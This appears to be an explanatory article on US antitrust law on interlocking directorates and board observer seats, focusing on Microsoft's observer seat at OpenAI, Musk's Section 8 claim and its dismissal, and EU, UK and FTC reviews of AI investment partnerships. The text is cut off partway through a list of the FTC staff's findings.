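# Antitrust scrutiny of board observer seats and interlocking directorates at AI firms

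## What is an interlocking directorate, and when does US law forbid it?

An interlocking directorate exists when the same person, or people representing the same company, serve as directors or officers of two companies. In the United States, Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids this when the two are competing corporations above certain sizes. The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the rule. It now matters for artificial intelligence because the companies and funds that finance AI developers often get voting or non-voting board seats as well. Microsoft held a non-voting board seat at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, until July 2024, and the Justice Department has investigated Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose partners sit on the boards of rival data and AI companies. Neither arrangement is the simple case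 that Congress had in mind in 1914.

A director is a member of the board that oversees a corporation for its shareholders, and votes on matters such as strategy, large deals and the choice of chief executive. An officer is a senior executive who runs the business. A board observer may attend board meetings and receive board papers but cannot vote. Section 8 names directors and officers but does not mention observers.

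The ban is meant to prevent rivals from coordinating and from learning each other's confidential plans. Somebody who helps set prices and product plans at two rivals can steer each away from the other's customers without a secret meeting. A director of an AI developer might also learn when its next model will go on sale and at what price, which would be valuable to a rival. Having a vote matters for coordination but much less for access to information, since an observer reads the same papers as everyone else in the room.

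These worries are older than the statute. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2023), written when Khan led the FTC, traces them to congressional reports of 1887, 1912 and 1913, which described firms using shared directors to win favours or exclusive treatment from suppliers and customers. Louis Brandeis, the leading campaigner against the practice before he joined the Supreme Court, objected to interlocks between rivals because they suppress competition, and to interlocks between companies that trade with each other because "no man can serve two masters". Section 8 covers only interlocks between rivals, so it does not stop a chip supplier and its customer from sharing a director unless the two also compete.

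### The elements of Section 8

The statute, in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, bars anyone from serving as a "director or officer" of two corporations at once if the corporations meet its other conditions. The two roles can differ, so a chief executive of one company who sits on the other's board creates an interlock, just as a director of both does. Here, "officer" means only someone the board itself elects or chooses, so a division manager hired by the chief executive does not count.

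Both businesses must be corporations engaged in commerce, and banks are exempt. The law's use of the word "corporation" dates from 1914, before limited liability companies existed, and much private investment now runs through them and through limited partnerships. Khan argued that the ban also covers these businesses, since they compete in the same way whatever their legal form. The FTC takes this position and has written it into a settlement, which does not carry the authority of a court ruling.

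The competitor test requires the two corporations to be competitors "by virtue of their business and location of operation", so that an agreement between them to stop competing would break the antitrust laws. The test is fairly easy to meet, because agreements between rivals to fix prices or divide up customers break those laws. In a 1983 decision that Khan cites, the FTC held that the test only establishes that the two companies' interests overlap enough to make collusion a concern, and does not measure market power or competitive effects.

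The prohibition applies only if both corporations exceed a size threshold, measured by each one's capital, surplus and undivided profits at the end of its last completed fiscal year. This balance-sheet figure can be far from the valuation investors put on a start-up. The statute sets the threshold at $10 million and requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to adjust it every year in line with gross national product. According to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026), the threshold has been $54,402,000 since January 16, 2026.

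Even then, three exceptions permit the interlock where the overlap is small. They depend on competitive sales, meaning a company's sales of products or services that compete with those of the other company in the interlock. The interlock is lawful if any one of these holds:

- either company's competitive sales are below $5,440,200 (the 2026 figure);
- either company's competitive sales are below 2% of its own total sales;
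- each company's competitive sales are below 4% of its own total sales.

A person who was eligible when elected may stay on for a one-year grace period after an event that ends their eligibility, such as the two companies becoming rivals.

Antitrust lawyers say that an interlock with these elements is illegal "per se", which means a plaintiff need not also show that prices rose or that any secret changed hands. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), which gave a court the government's view of the law in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, relies on *TRW v. FTC* for this rule. In that 1981 case, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a violation does not require proof of an actual anticompetitive effect. Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for anticompetitive conduct before anyone used it. In keeping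 with that aim, the FTC can, after a hearing, order the company to stop the violation and remove the director.

### A worked example

Northgate and Quill are two invented companies, and one woman sits on both boards. Northgate sells AI models, a coding assistant and a large line of office software. Quill, a younger company, sells a coding assistant and some consulting. Northgate has $900 million of capital, surplus and undivided profits and total sales of $1 billion, including $30 million from its coding assistant. Quill has $120 million of capital, surplus and undivided profits and total sales of $50 million, including $20 million from its coding assistant.

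| Test (2026 figures) | Northgate | Quill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, surplus and undivided profits above $54,402,000 at both | $900 million | $120 million | Both exceed it, so Section 8 can apply |
| Competitive sales below $5,440,200 at either | $30 million | $20 million | No exception |
| Competitive sales below 2% of total sales at either | 3% | 40% | No exception |
| Competitive sales below 4% of total sales at each | 3% | 40% | No exception, because of Quill |

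The companies compete, both are large enough and no exception applies, so the director must give up one of the seats.

The answer changes if growth in office software raises Northgate's total sales to $2 billion while the coding assistant still brings in $30 million. Competitive sales are then 1.5% of Northgate's total, so the 2% exception applies and the same woman may sit on both boards. This is true even though the coding market hasn't changed and Quill still depends on it for 40% of its revenue. Because the exception measures competitive sales as a share of total sales, it favors very large companies. A company with total sales of $250 billion could have almost $5 billion of competitive sales and remain under 2%.

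Or suppose that Quill has just launched its assistant and sold $4 million of it last year. Those sales are below the $5,440,200 threshold, so the interlock is lawful whatever Quill's valuation. This may be the more important case for AI developers, because a company can be a serious rival in research well before it has much to sell. If Quill's competitive sales then rose to $20 million, a director who was eligible when both companies elected her would have the one-year grace period to leave.

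Deciding which sales count is harder than calculating the percentages. For example, whether a general-purpose chatbot competes with a coding assistant could determine whether a company is above or below a percentage threshold.

### Section 5 and deputization

Some arrangements raise the same fears but do not fit the wording of Section 8, and for these the FTC has Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 forbids "unfair methods of competition", and courts have allowed the agency to use it against conduct that comes close to violating the other antitrust laws or runs against their spirit. In a November 2022 policy statement, the FTC gave the example of interlocks between competing firms "not covered by the literal language of the Clayton Act". On that reading, Section 5 might reach a board observer who passes a rival's plans to an employer, or a manager shared by two partnerships.

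It is uncertain whether Section 5 reaches interlocks that Section 8 does not, and the precedents are mostly the FTC's own. In a 1977 case against the food company Kraftco, the agency concluded that some interlocks could not escape through the "allegedly porous wording" of Section 8. It reached a similar view that year about a savings association, but withdrew the order in 1979 after an appeals court sent the case back on other grounds. FTC commissioners have also disagreed. When the agency joined the Justice Department's 2025 filing, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the filing but said its Section 5 argument did not "necessarily correctly describe the law". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) objects to the breadth of the 2022 policy for a different reason, arguing that ambiguous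 criteria raise compliance costs and discourage legitimate competition.

Companies can also get around the wording by sending two people to rival boards instead of one. *Deputization and Parent-Subsidiary Interlocks Under Section 8 of the Clayton Act*, a law review note, observes that American corporations have used "an array of methods" to frustrate the rule. Under the theory of deputization, a firm itself serves on a board through the person it sends there, so two of its people on rival boards can form an interlock. The Justice Department and the FTC both accept this theory and have used it repeatedly in recent enforcement.

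### How cases end

In May 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Apple and Google, which shared two directors. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, had been on Apple's board since August 2006. Arthur Levinson, a former chief executive of the biotechnology company Genentech, had joined Apple's board in 2000 and Google's in 2004, according to *Why Levinson picked Apple over Google* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2009). The two companies had since expanded into each other's markets, which is the situation the grace period is meant for. Schmidt left Apple's board in August. Apple explained that he would otherwise have had to sit out large parts of its meetings, according to *Google CEO Leaves Apple Board As Companies Compete* (WBUR, 2009). Levinson left Google's board in October, and the FTC commended all concerned for resolving the matter "without the need for litigation".

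The Justice Department began a broader campaign in 2022. That October, seven directors resigned from their boards after the Antitrust Division raised concerns, according to the department's *Directors Resign from the Boards of Five Companies*. The companies and directors admitted no liability. Two of the five cases involved deputization. In one, the department said that the investment firm Thoma Bravo had itself served on the boards of two competing software companies, SolarWinds and Dynatrace, because the same director represented it on both. He resigned, as did two other Thoma Bravo representatives on the SolarWinds board. In January 2025, the department told the court in the Musk case that it had unwound or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies in a few years. One was the video game company Epic Games, where the Chinese technology company Tencent withdrew two directors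 and gave up its right to appoint directors or observers on its own.

The FTC went further in an August 2023 complaint against EQT, the largest US gas producer, and Quantum Energy Partners, a private equity firm, which competed in the Appalachian Basin. It alleged violations of both Section 8 and Section 5. Quantum had agreed to sell natural gas businesses to EQT for about $5.2 billion, half of it in EQT shares, and EQT had promised to help Quantum's chief executive, or another person Quantum chose, join its board. The Federal Trade Commission's *EQT and Quantum; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid* (2023) treats the choice of person as irrelevant, on the ground that anyone Quantum appointed would be its agent.

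Quantum and EQT agreed to a consent order, a binding settlement that can last ten years. It bars Quantum from taking the seat, requires it to sell its EQT shares, and requires it to get the FTC's approval before joining the board of any of the basin's seven largest producers. Khan called it the agency's first formal Section 8 enforcement in nearly forty years. Quantum later asked the FTC to set the order aside, and the FTC refused by a 3-0 vote. The order is the strongest recent statement of the FTC's views on partnerships and deputization, but because the companies agreed to it, no judge had to decide whether those views are correct.

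By September 2025, three people who sat on the boards of both Sevita Health and Beacon Specialized Living Services, two providers of care for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, had resigned from Sevita's board. The companies had common private equity ownership, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Continues Clayton Section 8 Enforcement Efforts on Interlocking Directorates* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission urged firms to check for overlaps whenever a new investor adds directors, but it brought no formal proceeding and asked for no consent order. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *US Antitrust Agencies Continue to Focus on Interlocking Directorates*, describes this as consistent with how the agencies have usually handled such matters.

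According to Khan, the FTC filed thirteen complaints about interlocks between 1914 and 1965 and dropped twelve of them when the directors resigned. Resigning from one board is easy for the director and solves the agency's problem at once, so judges have had little to decide. In 2012 a federal appeals court put the chance of a government suit over an interlock at "not even 1%" and thought that the most recent contested case might be one that began in 1978. The FTC was stricter in the 1970s and 1980s and insisted on consent orders even after directors had left, but Congress narrowed the statute in 1990 by raising the size threshold and adding the three sales exceptions. In 2017 a senior FTC official wrote that there was still no litigated case interpreting those amendments. Lawyers who advise an AI company on the 2% and 4% tests have therefore had very little to rely on beyond the text of the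 statute.

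## Was Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI unlawful?

No court has decided whether Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI was unlawful. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival developer, xAI, raised the question before a federal judge in California in November 2024. The judge dismissed the claim because the observer had left before Musk brought it, but the case filings set out the arguments at length. The purpose of Section 8 counts against Microsoft, but its wording may not cover a non-voting seat.

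### Two people and two kinds of seat

Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, joined Microsoft's board in 2017. He also sat on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He was a voting director of both companies, which is the arrangement Section 8 describes, so the only doubts are whether the companies competed and how much they sold.

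Deannah Templeton's case is harder. Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who worked on partnerships, was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft itself served on OpenAI's board through her, under the deputization theory, so the claim did not depend on her having a seat on Microsoft's own board. They also needed the court to accept that an observer counts as a director.

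Microsoft got the seat after OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They reinstated him within days, and the board members behind the firing left. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that his company would never again "get surprised like this". Microsoft had its observer eight days after the interview, according to *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024), a court filing by Musk's lawyers. The lawyers treated the interview as proof that Microsoft wanted the seat to coordinate business decisions with OpenAI. It could equally show that an investor with a reported $13 billion at stake wanted some warning of the next boardroom dispute.

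### Why Microsoft gave up the seat

On July 9, 2024, Microsoft wrote to OpenAI that it was giving up the observer role "effective immediately". Microsoft said it no longer needed the role because the new board had made "significant progress" over eight months, according to ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat as antitrust scrutiny of artificial intelligence pacts*.

Apple, which had recently agreed to bring ChatGPT to the iPhone, was due to take a similar role (Bass, 2024, *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*). It never took the seat. OpenAI said it would have no observers after Microsoft left but would not comment directly on Apple's decision, so it is hard to tell whether Apple changed its mind or OpenAI withdrew the offer.

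OpenAI planned regular meetings instead, both for its commercial partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and for financial backers like Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital. It said it would use them to share progress on its mission and strengthen collaboration on safety and security. OpenAI can choose what to disclose at these meetings, whereas an observer usually gets the board's papers. Some commercially sensitive information could still reach a rival through the meetings, and Section 8 does not regulate investor meetings.

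The press mostly attributed the exit to pressure from regulators. Semafor's *Microsoft, Apple drop their OpenAI board seats as international antitrust scrutiny grows* (2024) called Microsoft's and Apple's decisions "likely a response" to antitrust scrutiny. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer in London, said it was "not hard to conclude" that such scrutiny had heavily influenced Microsoft. This explanation fits the timing, since authorities in the US, the EU and the UK were all examining the partnership that summer, but it is an inference, and Microsoft gave a different reason. When Musk's lawyers made the same argument in court, the judge said they had presented "no concrete evidence" of regulators' suspicion.

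### Were the companies competitors?

A few weeks after giving up its observer seat, Microsoft named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the "emerging competitors" to its AI products in its annual report for the year to June 30, 2024. It noted that many of these companies were also current or potential partners. It also listed OpenAI and Google as competitors in search and news advertising. Entrepreneur pointed out that Microsoft's previous annual report had mentioned OpenAI only as a partner.

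The fiscal year in question covers almost all of Templeton's time as an observer. Companies tend to list competitors broadly in annual reports, so such a list is not an admission that Section 8 applies. Still, the competitor test is fairly easy to meet, and Microsoft went further in December 2024, telling the court that the two companies "compete vigorously with each other and many others", according to The Star's *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024).

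That statement helped Microsoft with one part of the lawsuit and hurt it with another. Musk also accused the two companies of conspiring to keep investors away from xAI, and independent rivals look less like conspirators. But liability under Section 8 depends on the companies being rivals. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* (2025) reported that Microsoft also argued its relationship with OpenAI was vertical, like that of any investor and the business it invests in. The two descriptions are compatible, because Microsoft can finance OpenAI, use OpenAI's models in its own AI assistant, Copilot, and compete with ChatGPT for the same customers.

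The claim about Hoffman depends on when Microsoft and OpenAI became competitors. Toberoff and Parkkinen asserted that the companies had competed throughout, but they compared ChatGPT with Copilot, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. If the competition began then, Hoffman's departure about four months later fell well within the one-year grace period. But OpenAI was selling access to its models before ChatGPT, so a court would have needed evidence of when the competition began.

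Musk's lawyers said that none of the exceptions for small overlaps applied and that the defendants had the burden of proving otherwise. For Microsoft, the outcome could depend on which sales count toward the 2% limit. Copilot subscriptions alone might fall below it, but including the whole search and advertising business, where Microsoft named OpenAI as a rival, would add a great deal. Nobody calculated these figures in court.

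### Did OpenAI's structure matter?

Section 8 applies to corporations, and OpenAI combined several legal forms. The defendants listed in OpenAI (2025), the company's answer to Musk's suit, include OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit corporation, and many limited liability companies (LLCs) and partnerships below it. Hoffman and Templeton attended the nonprofit's board, so the seat was at a corporation. The statute has no exemption for nonprofits.

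The statute is harder to apply because much of the commercial business belonged to the nonprofit's LLCs. A defendant could argue that the nonprofit itself sold little or nothing in competition with Microsoft, and that its LLCs' sales should not count as its own. One could reply that the nonprofit's board controlled the whole group, so anyone in its meetings could learn about the products whichever entity sold them. This reply fits the statute's purpose better than its wording, but the judge did not have to decide the question.

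### Does an observer count as a director?

Section 8 defines "officer" but not "director." Toberoff and Parkkinen conceded that no case seemed to have dealt with an interlock created by a non-voting director, and they based their argument on the purpose of the ban. They wrote that an observer has the same access to sensitive information as a director and can take it back to an employer. On this view, an observer's lack of a vote doesn't matter, because coordination requires only an opportunity to talk.

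They also acknowledged contrary decisions in other areas of law. A federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial court in Washington State in 2022 had held that non-voting directors were not "directors" in cases about liability for what a corporation did or failed to do. Musk's lawyers answered that voting matters in those cases because only people with votes can act for the company, while Section 8 concerns opportunities for collusion.

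This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't overcome the statute's text. Section 8 defines an officer by formal position, and a judge might assume Congress thought of directors the same way. Ordinary usage also favors Microsoft, since boards create the observer role for people who will not be directors.

The U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC sided with Musk on the law in their statement of interest, filed on January 10, 2025, ten days before the change of administration. They wrote that an observer "may be" a director "in certain circumstances", and gave the example of a company that sends someone to observe a meeting that Section 8 would otherwise put off limits. This is narrower than claiming that every observer is a director, but elsewhere in the filing they wrote without qualification that an individual cannot evade liability by serving as an observer.

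The agencies relied mainly on *Square D v. Schneider*, a 1991 decision by a New York trial court. The judge refused to let a company escape Section 8 by giving its agents on a competitor's board a title other than officer or director. The law firm BCLP objected in *Disconnecting Companies* (2025) that the agencies had cited only "decades-old trial court decisions" for their position on observers.

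A 2020 statement by two FTC commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, suggests that there were doubts within the FTC about whether the text of Section 8 covered observers. They criticized an observer seat in a case about the tobacco company Altria and the e-cigarette maker Juul, writing that observers "don't have a vote" but "they certainly have a say". Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ* (2025), a law firm's memo, quotes their conclusion that the arrangement undermined a key purpose of Section 8 and was therefore unlawful under Section 5. They would have had little need for Section 5 if they had thought that Section 8 plainly covered observers.

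### The rest of the government's filing

The Justice Department and the FTC took no position on the facts or on whether Musk should win. OpenAI had told the court that there was "no live 'case or controversy'" because Hoffman and Templeton had both left the board. In their second argument, the agencies replied that a resignation does not by itself end a Section 8 claim. They cited the 1981 appeals court decision *TRW v. FTC*. The director in that case had resigned, decided not to stand for re-election and sworn to avoid such directorships in future, but the court let the case continue because the company might still break the same law with a different interlock.

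The agencies added that the harm can continue after a shared director resigns. A company that learned a rival's plans through that director can still use them for as long as they remain sensitive. BCLP noted that the agencies had cited no case supporting this conclusion and had historically accepted resignation as resolving the matter. The argument still makes sense, particularly for AI developers, whose plans for future models may stay valuable for some time after a board meeting.

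In their third argument, the agencies suggested that the judge could consider whether the alleged interlocks violated Section 5. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but Musk had sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which state courts interpret with help from Section 5 cases.

Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak would have left this part out. Ferguson explained that California courts may borrow from Section 5, but a ruling on California's law cannot change what the FTC may do under Section 5, so the agency had no direct interest in that claim. He also doubted that the argument described the law correctly. Both commissioners supported the filing as a whole because of "the importance of the remaining issues", which included the argument about observers. Cadwalader therefore described the commission's position on observers as unanimous, and advised companies to include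 observer seats when they screen directors for conflicts.

Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said he was glad that the agencies "share our view of the law". OpenAI referred Law360 to the brief it had filed against the injunction.

### The March 2025 ruling

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Musk's motion for an injunction on February 4, 2025. She voiced "significant concerns" about the two people connected to Microsoft on OpenAI's board, according to Value the Markets' *Judge says Elon Musk's claims of harm from OpenAI are a 'stretch'*. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) reported that she also criticized Musk's filings as vague and broad and indicated that she would probably deny the injunction. She denied it on March 4.

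Musk had asked for an order to bar interlocks between Microsoft and OpenAI while the case continued, and to stop both companies from benefiting from information they had wrongly obtained through the interlocks. Gonzalez Rogers began with standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an actual or threatened injury that the court can remedy. If Musk and xAI lacked standing, she could not consider whether anyone had broken Section 8.

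The timing of Musk's Section 8 claim decided the matter. He filed his first complaint on August 5, 2024, less than a month after Templeton left, but did not mention Section 8. When he added the claim on November 14 and named Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton as defendants, Templeton had been gone for four months and Hoffman for well over a year.

Musk's lawyers relied on *United States v. W.T. Grant*, the Supreme Court's 1953 decision about interlocks. The director in that case resigned straight after the government sued, and the defendants asked the court to drop the case. The Supreme Court held that stopping the conduct did not make the case moot, so a court could still decide it. Otherwise, a defendant could wait for the case to end and return "to his old ways".

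Gonzalez Rogers held that this rule protects a case that was valid when it began. She took the rule's limit from *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), in which the government argued that courts should presume future injury even when a defendant stops before anyone sues. The Supreme Court refused to let the rule create standing in this way, saying that this "makes a sword out of a shield". A plaintiff has to show a present or threatened injury at the outset, and past illegal conduct is not enough.

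She then relied on *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), which explains why the difference matters. A plaintiff starting a case has to show that the conduct will probably occur or continue. Once a valid case is under way, a defendant who claims to have stopped has to show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to return. Musk had the plaintiff's burden, and the presumption in *W.T. Grant* could not relieve him of it.

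| Case | Who sued | When the conduct stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W.T. Grant* (1953) | US government | Just after the complaint | Case not moot |
| *TRW* (1981) | FTC | Before the complaint | Case not moot |
| *Steel Co.* (1998) | Citizens' group | Before the complaint | No standing |
| *Musk v. OpenAI*, Section 8 claim (2025) | Musk and xAI | Months before the claim | No standing |

*TRW* was the better precedent for Musk, because the director there had also left before the FTC filed its complaint. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that she could not follow it on this point without contradicting the later Supreme Court decisions.

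To show that the interlocks might resume, Musk's lawyers submitted articles and interviews in which Hoffman suggested he had been unhappy to leave OpenAI's board. The judge did not think his regret amounted to a threat of return. She denied the injunction on this claim and, in a footnote, dismissed the claim itself.

The judge's reasoning about the board seats is persuasive, but her reasoning about the information is less developed. In the passage she quoted from *Steel Co.*, past conduct is insufficient for standing only if it has no "continuing, present adverse effects". Musk's lawyers and the government had both argued that retained secrets were such an effect. The judge stated that the plaintiffs could not show an injury when they filed, but she did not discuss this theory separately. A plaintiff with evidence that a rival was still using specific board papers might have a stronger case.

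The ruling makes it important for private plaintiffs to sue quickly, because a company that expects a Section 8 suit can now end the interlock before the suit is filed. Private plaintiffs seldom bring these claims anyway, because the statute provides no damages, as BCLP explained. The FTC, however, can start a case before its own administrative judges, where the constitutional rule on standing does not apply.

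### The trial on other claims

Templeton and Hoffman cited the ruling in April 2025 when they asked the judge to drop them from the lawsuit, according to MLex's *Microsoft defendants advocate in US for dismissal from Musk's OpenAI lawsuit* (2025). By April 2026, the only claim left against Microsoft was that it had aided and abetted a breach of charitable trust, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing.

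The trial in the spring of 2026 concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission and whether its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. On May 18 an advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that she dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft. The jury did not consider Section 8. Gonzalez Rogers's 2025 ruling on it is a trial court's decision about standing, so it does not bind a judge who hears a case about an observer still attending a rival's board meetings.

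## How do regulators judge an investor's influence without a board vote?

Section 8 depends on who sits on a board, but merger control, the law under which authorities review acquisitions, depends on how much power an investor has gained over a company. A board seat is only one way to gain that power. The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on this basis and concluded that they could not review it as a merger. The Commission found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft had considerable influence but had held it since 2019, too long ago to review. In the US, the FTC studied such partnerships but did not rule on them.

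### The EU test of lasting control

The EU Merger Regulation applies only when a deal changes who controls a company "on a lasting basis". An investor has control if it can exercise decisive influence, which in practice means deciding or blocking matters such as the budget, the business plan and the choice of senior managers. A minority shareholder with the right vetoes can have control. In unusual cases, a supplier can too, if it owns shares in a company that depends on it. A board observer cannot decide or block any of these matters, so an observer seat adds almost nothing to the case that an investor has control.

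In January 2024 the Commission said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. That June, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in a speech that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission did not publish a reasoned decision, but the facts the CMA later set out fit that conclusion. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly the ordinary protections of a financial investor. Its part in Altman's return, which had alarmed regulators, lasted only a few days in November 2023 and did not amount to a standing power over strategy. Vestager added that the Commission was still asking whether exclusivity clauses between the two companies harmed competitors, which is a question for ordinary antitrust law.

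A large stake can fall below this test. Ryanair built up nearly 30% of a rival airline, Aer Lingus, and the Commission blocked its takeover bid in 2007. But the Commission concluded that it could not make Ryanair sell the shares, because they did not give Ryanair control, and an EU court agreed in 2010. The UK authority, applying a lower test, ordered Ryanair in 2013 to cut the stake to 5%. The Commission proposed in 2014 to review some non-controlling stakes too, then dropped the idea.

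EU law has no direct equivalent of Section 8 of the US Clayton Act, which lets enforcers demand a resignation before anyone has misused a board seat. Sitting on two rival boards does not by itself break EU law, so the European Commission has to prove that the rivals used a shared director or a shareholding to collude, in breach of the general ban on anticompetitive agreements. In June 2025 it fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for agreeing not to poach each other's staff, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up national markets. Delivery Hero had held a minority stake in Glovo for most of that time. The Commission found that the stake had made the collusion easier, but said that owning part of a competitor is not illegal in itself.

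The Commission opened a review of its merger guidelines in May 2025. Under the 2004 guidelines, cross-shareholdings between competitors are already a reason to examine a merger more closely. Revised guidelines could change how the Commission assesses minority stakes and board links in deals that already qualify for review, but changing which deals qualify would take legislation.

Some EU member states' merger laws cover more deals than the EU's. German law covers "competitively significant influence", and in November 2023 the German competition authority thought that Microsoft had probably acquired such influence over OpenAI in 2019. But it could not review the deal because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at the time.

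### The UK's three levels of influence

UK law recognizes three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behavior in the market. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy. Legal control comes with a controlling interest. An investor that moves up from one level to the next can trigger a new review, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. To review a deal, the CMA also needs to show that the target has enough UK turnover or that the two companies together supply more than 25% of some product or service.

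Material influence can come from shareholder votes, board representation, or other ties such as supply contracts and loans. Under the CMA's guidance, more than 25% of the votes is likely to be enough, and the authority may examine holdings of 15% or more. In AI cases it has also asked whether a developer depends so heavily on an investor's computing power, distribution or future cooperation that the investor can sway the developer's commercial decisions. This test fits the concern about board observers much better than the EU test does, because it covers influence without any formal right.

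By this standard, Microsoft acquired material influence over OpenAI with its first investment, in July 2019, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), and Microsoft accepted this. The agreements of 2019 and 2021 gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreement left it out. The CMA did not investigate in 2019, when OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, and it generally has only four months to act once a deal is complete and public. By the time OpenAI mattered to British customers, the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since increased its influence to de facto control.

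Altman's dismissal and return prompted the CMA to start examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on December 8, 2023. It spent almost fifteen months on this before formally launching a merger inquiry, which it closed the next day, March 5, 2025, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in OpenAI's boardroom crisis. OpenAI's directors told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing that they had fired Altman. Microsoft then hired him and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and he might not have returned without that support. But most of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to resign, and Microsoft had no decisive say over the new board.

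The rest of the analysis covered three possible sources of power.

Despite its investment, Microsoft had "relatively few formal governance rights". In practice, it dealt regularly with OpenAI's senior managers, and the CMA saw instances where it had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. This part of the analysis mentions the observer seat in one sentence, which cites its removal as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits. The CMA also cited the growth of the nonprofit's board from four members to ten, most of them independent, and OpenAI's success in raising money elsewhere.

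For years OpenAI could buy computing power only from Microsoft, which gave Microsoft a way to pressure it. In January 2025 the companies loosened this arrangement to let OpenAI build more capacity with other partners, mainly for research and training. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new capacity and remained the exclusive supplier for the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models.

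**Intellectual property.** Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI had to disclose certain information to it. The CMA described how, in early 2023, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. That collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did go ahead with a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

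The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy. The CMA placed particular weight on the new computing arrangements, which the companies had announced six weeks earlier. It acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between strong influence and control, and it did not say how it would have decided before January 2025. Because it lacked jurisdiction, it did not decide whether the partnership reduced competition.

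Outsiders can test this reasoning only in part, because the CMA removed many details at the companies' request. For example, the published version doesn't name the "five critical inputs" that OpenAI cited in a September 2024 submission about Microsoft's position over them. The submission also gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. OpenAI had first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but it was renegotiating with Microsoft around the time of the later submission, so it had reasons to stress its dependence.

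The CMA has found that some large technology companies have no material influence over the AI developers they finance. It reached this conclusion about Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, in a decision that the law firm Weil treats as a guide to how the authority assesses AI partnerships. In November 2024 it concluded the same about Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It had closed its review of Amazon and Anthropic that September without deciding whether Amazon had material influence, because the companies did not meet the size tests.

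The UK test covers lower levels of influence than the EU test, but it can miss growing influence over fast-growing companies. An investor can acquire material influence while a start-up is too small for the CMA to review, then increase that influence for years. The CMA cannot review those increases until the investor gains de facto control.

### The FTC's study

US merger law does not require an investor to have a minimum level of control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, although it exempts purely passive investments. The FTC examined the AI partnerships through a 6(b) study, which compels companies to supply information without accusing them of breaking the law, and did not apply the Section 7 test.

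In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information, which they did through September. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), written by the FTC's technology staff, covers three partnerships. According to press reports and company statements, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally.

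The staff found that some agreements gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, and that board seats and consultation rights gave it potential influence over the developer. Because the terms varied and the staff combined or anonymized confidential details, these findings do not show that any particular investor had a board seat.

The findings on information are more useful for judging what an observer seat adds. According to the FTC, the cloud companies could get:

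- intellectual property related to the developers' most advanced models;
- data on how the models performed and what infrastructure they would need;
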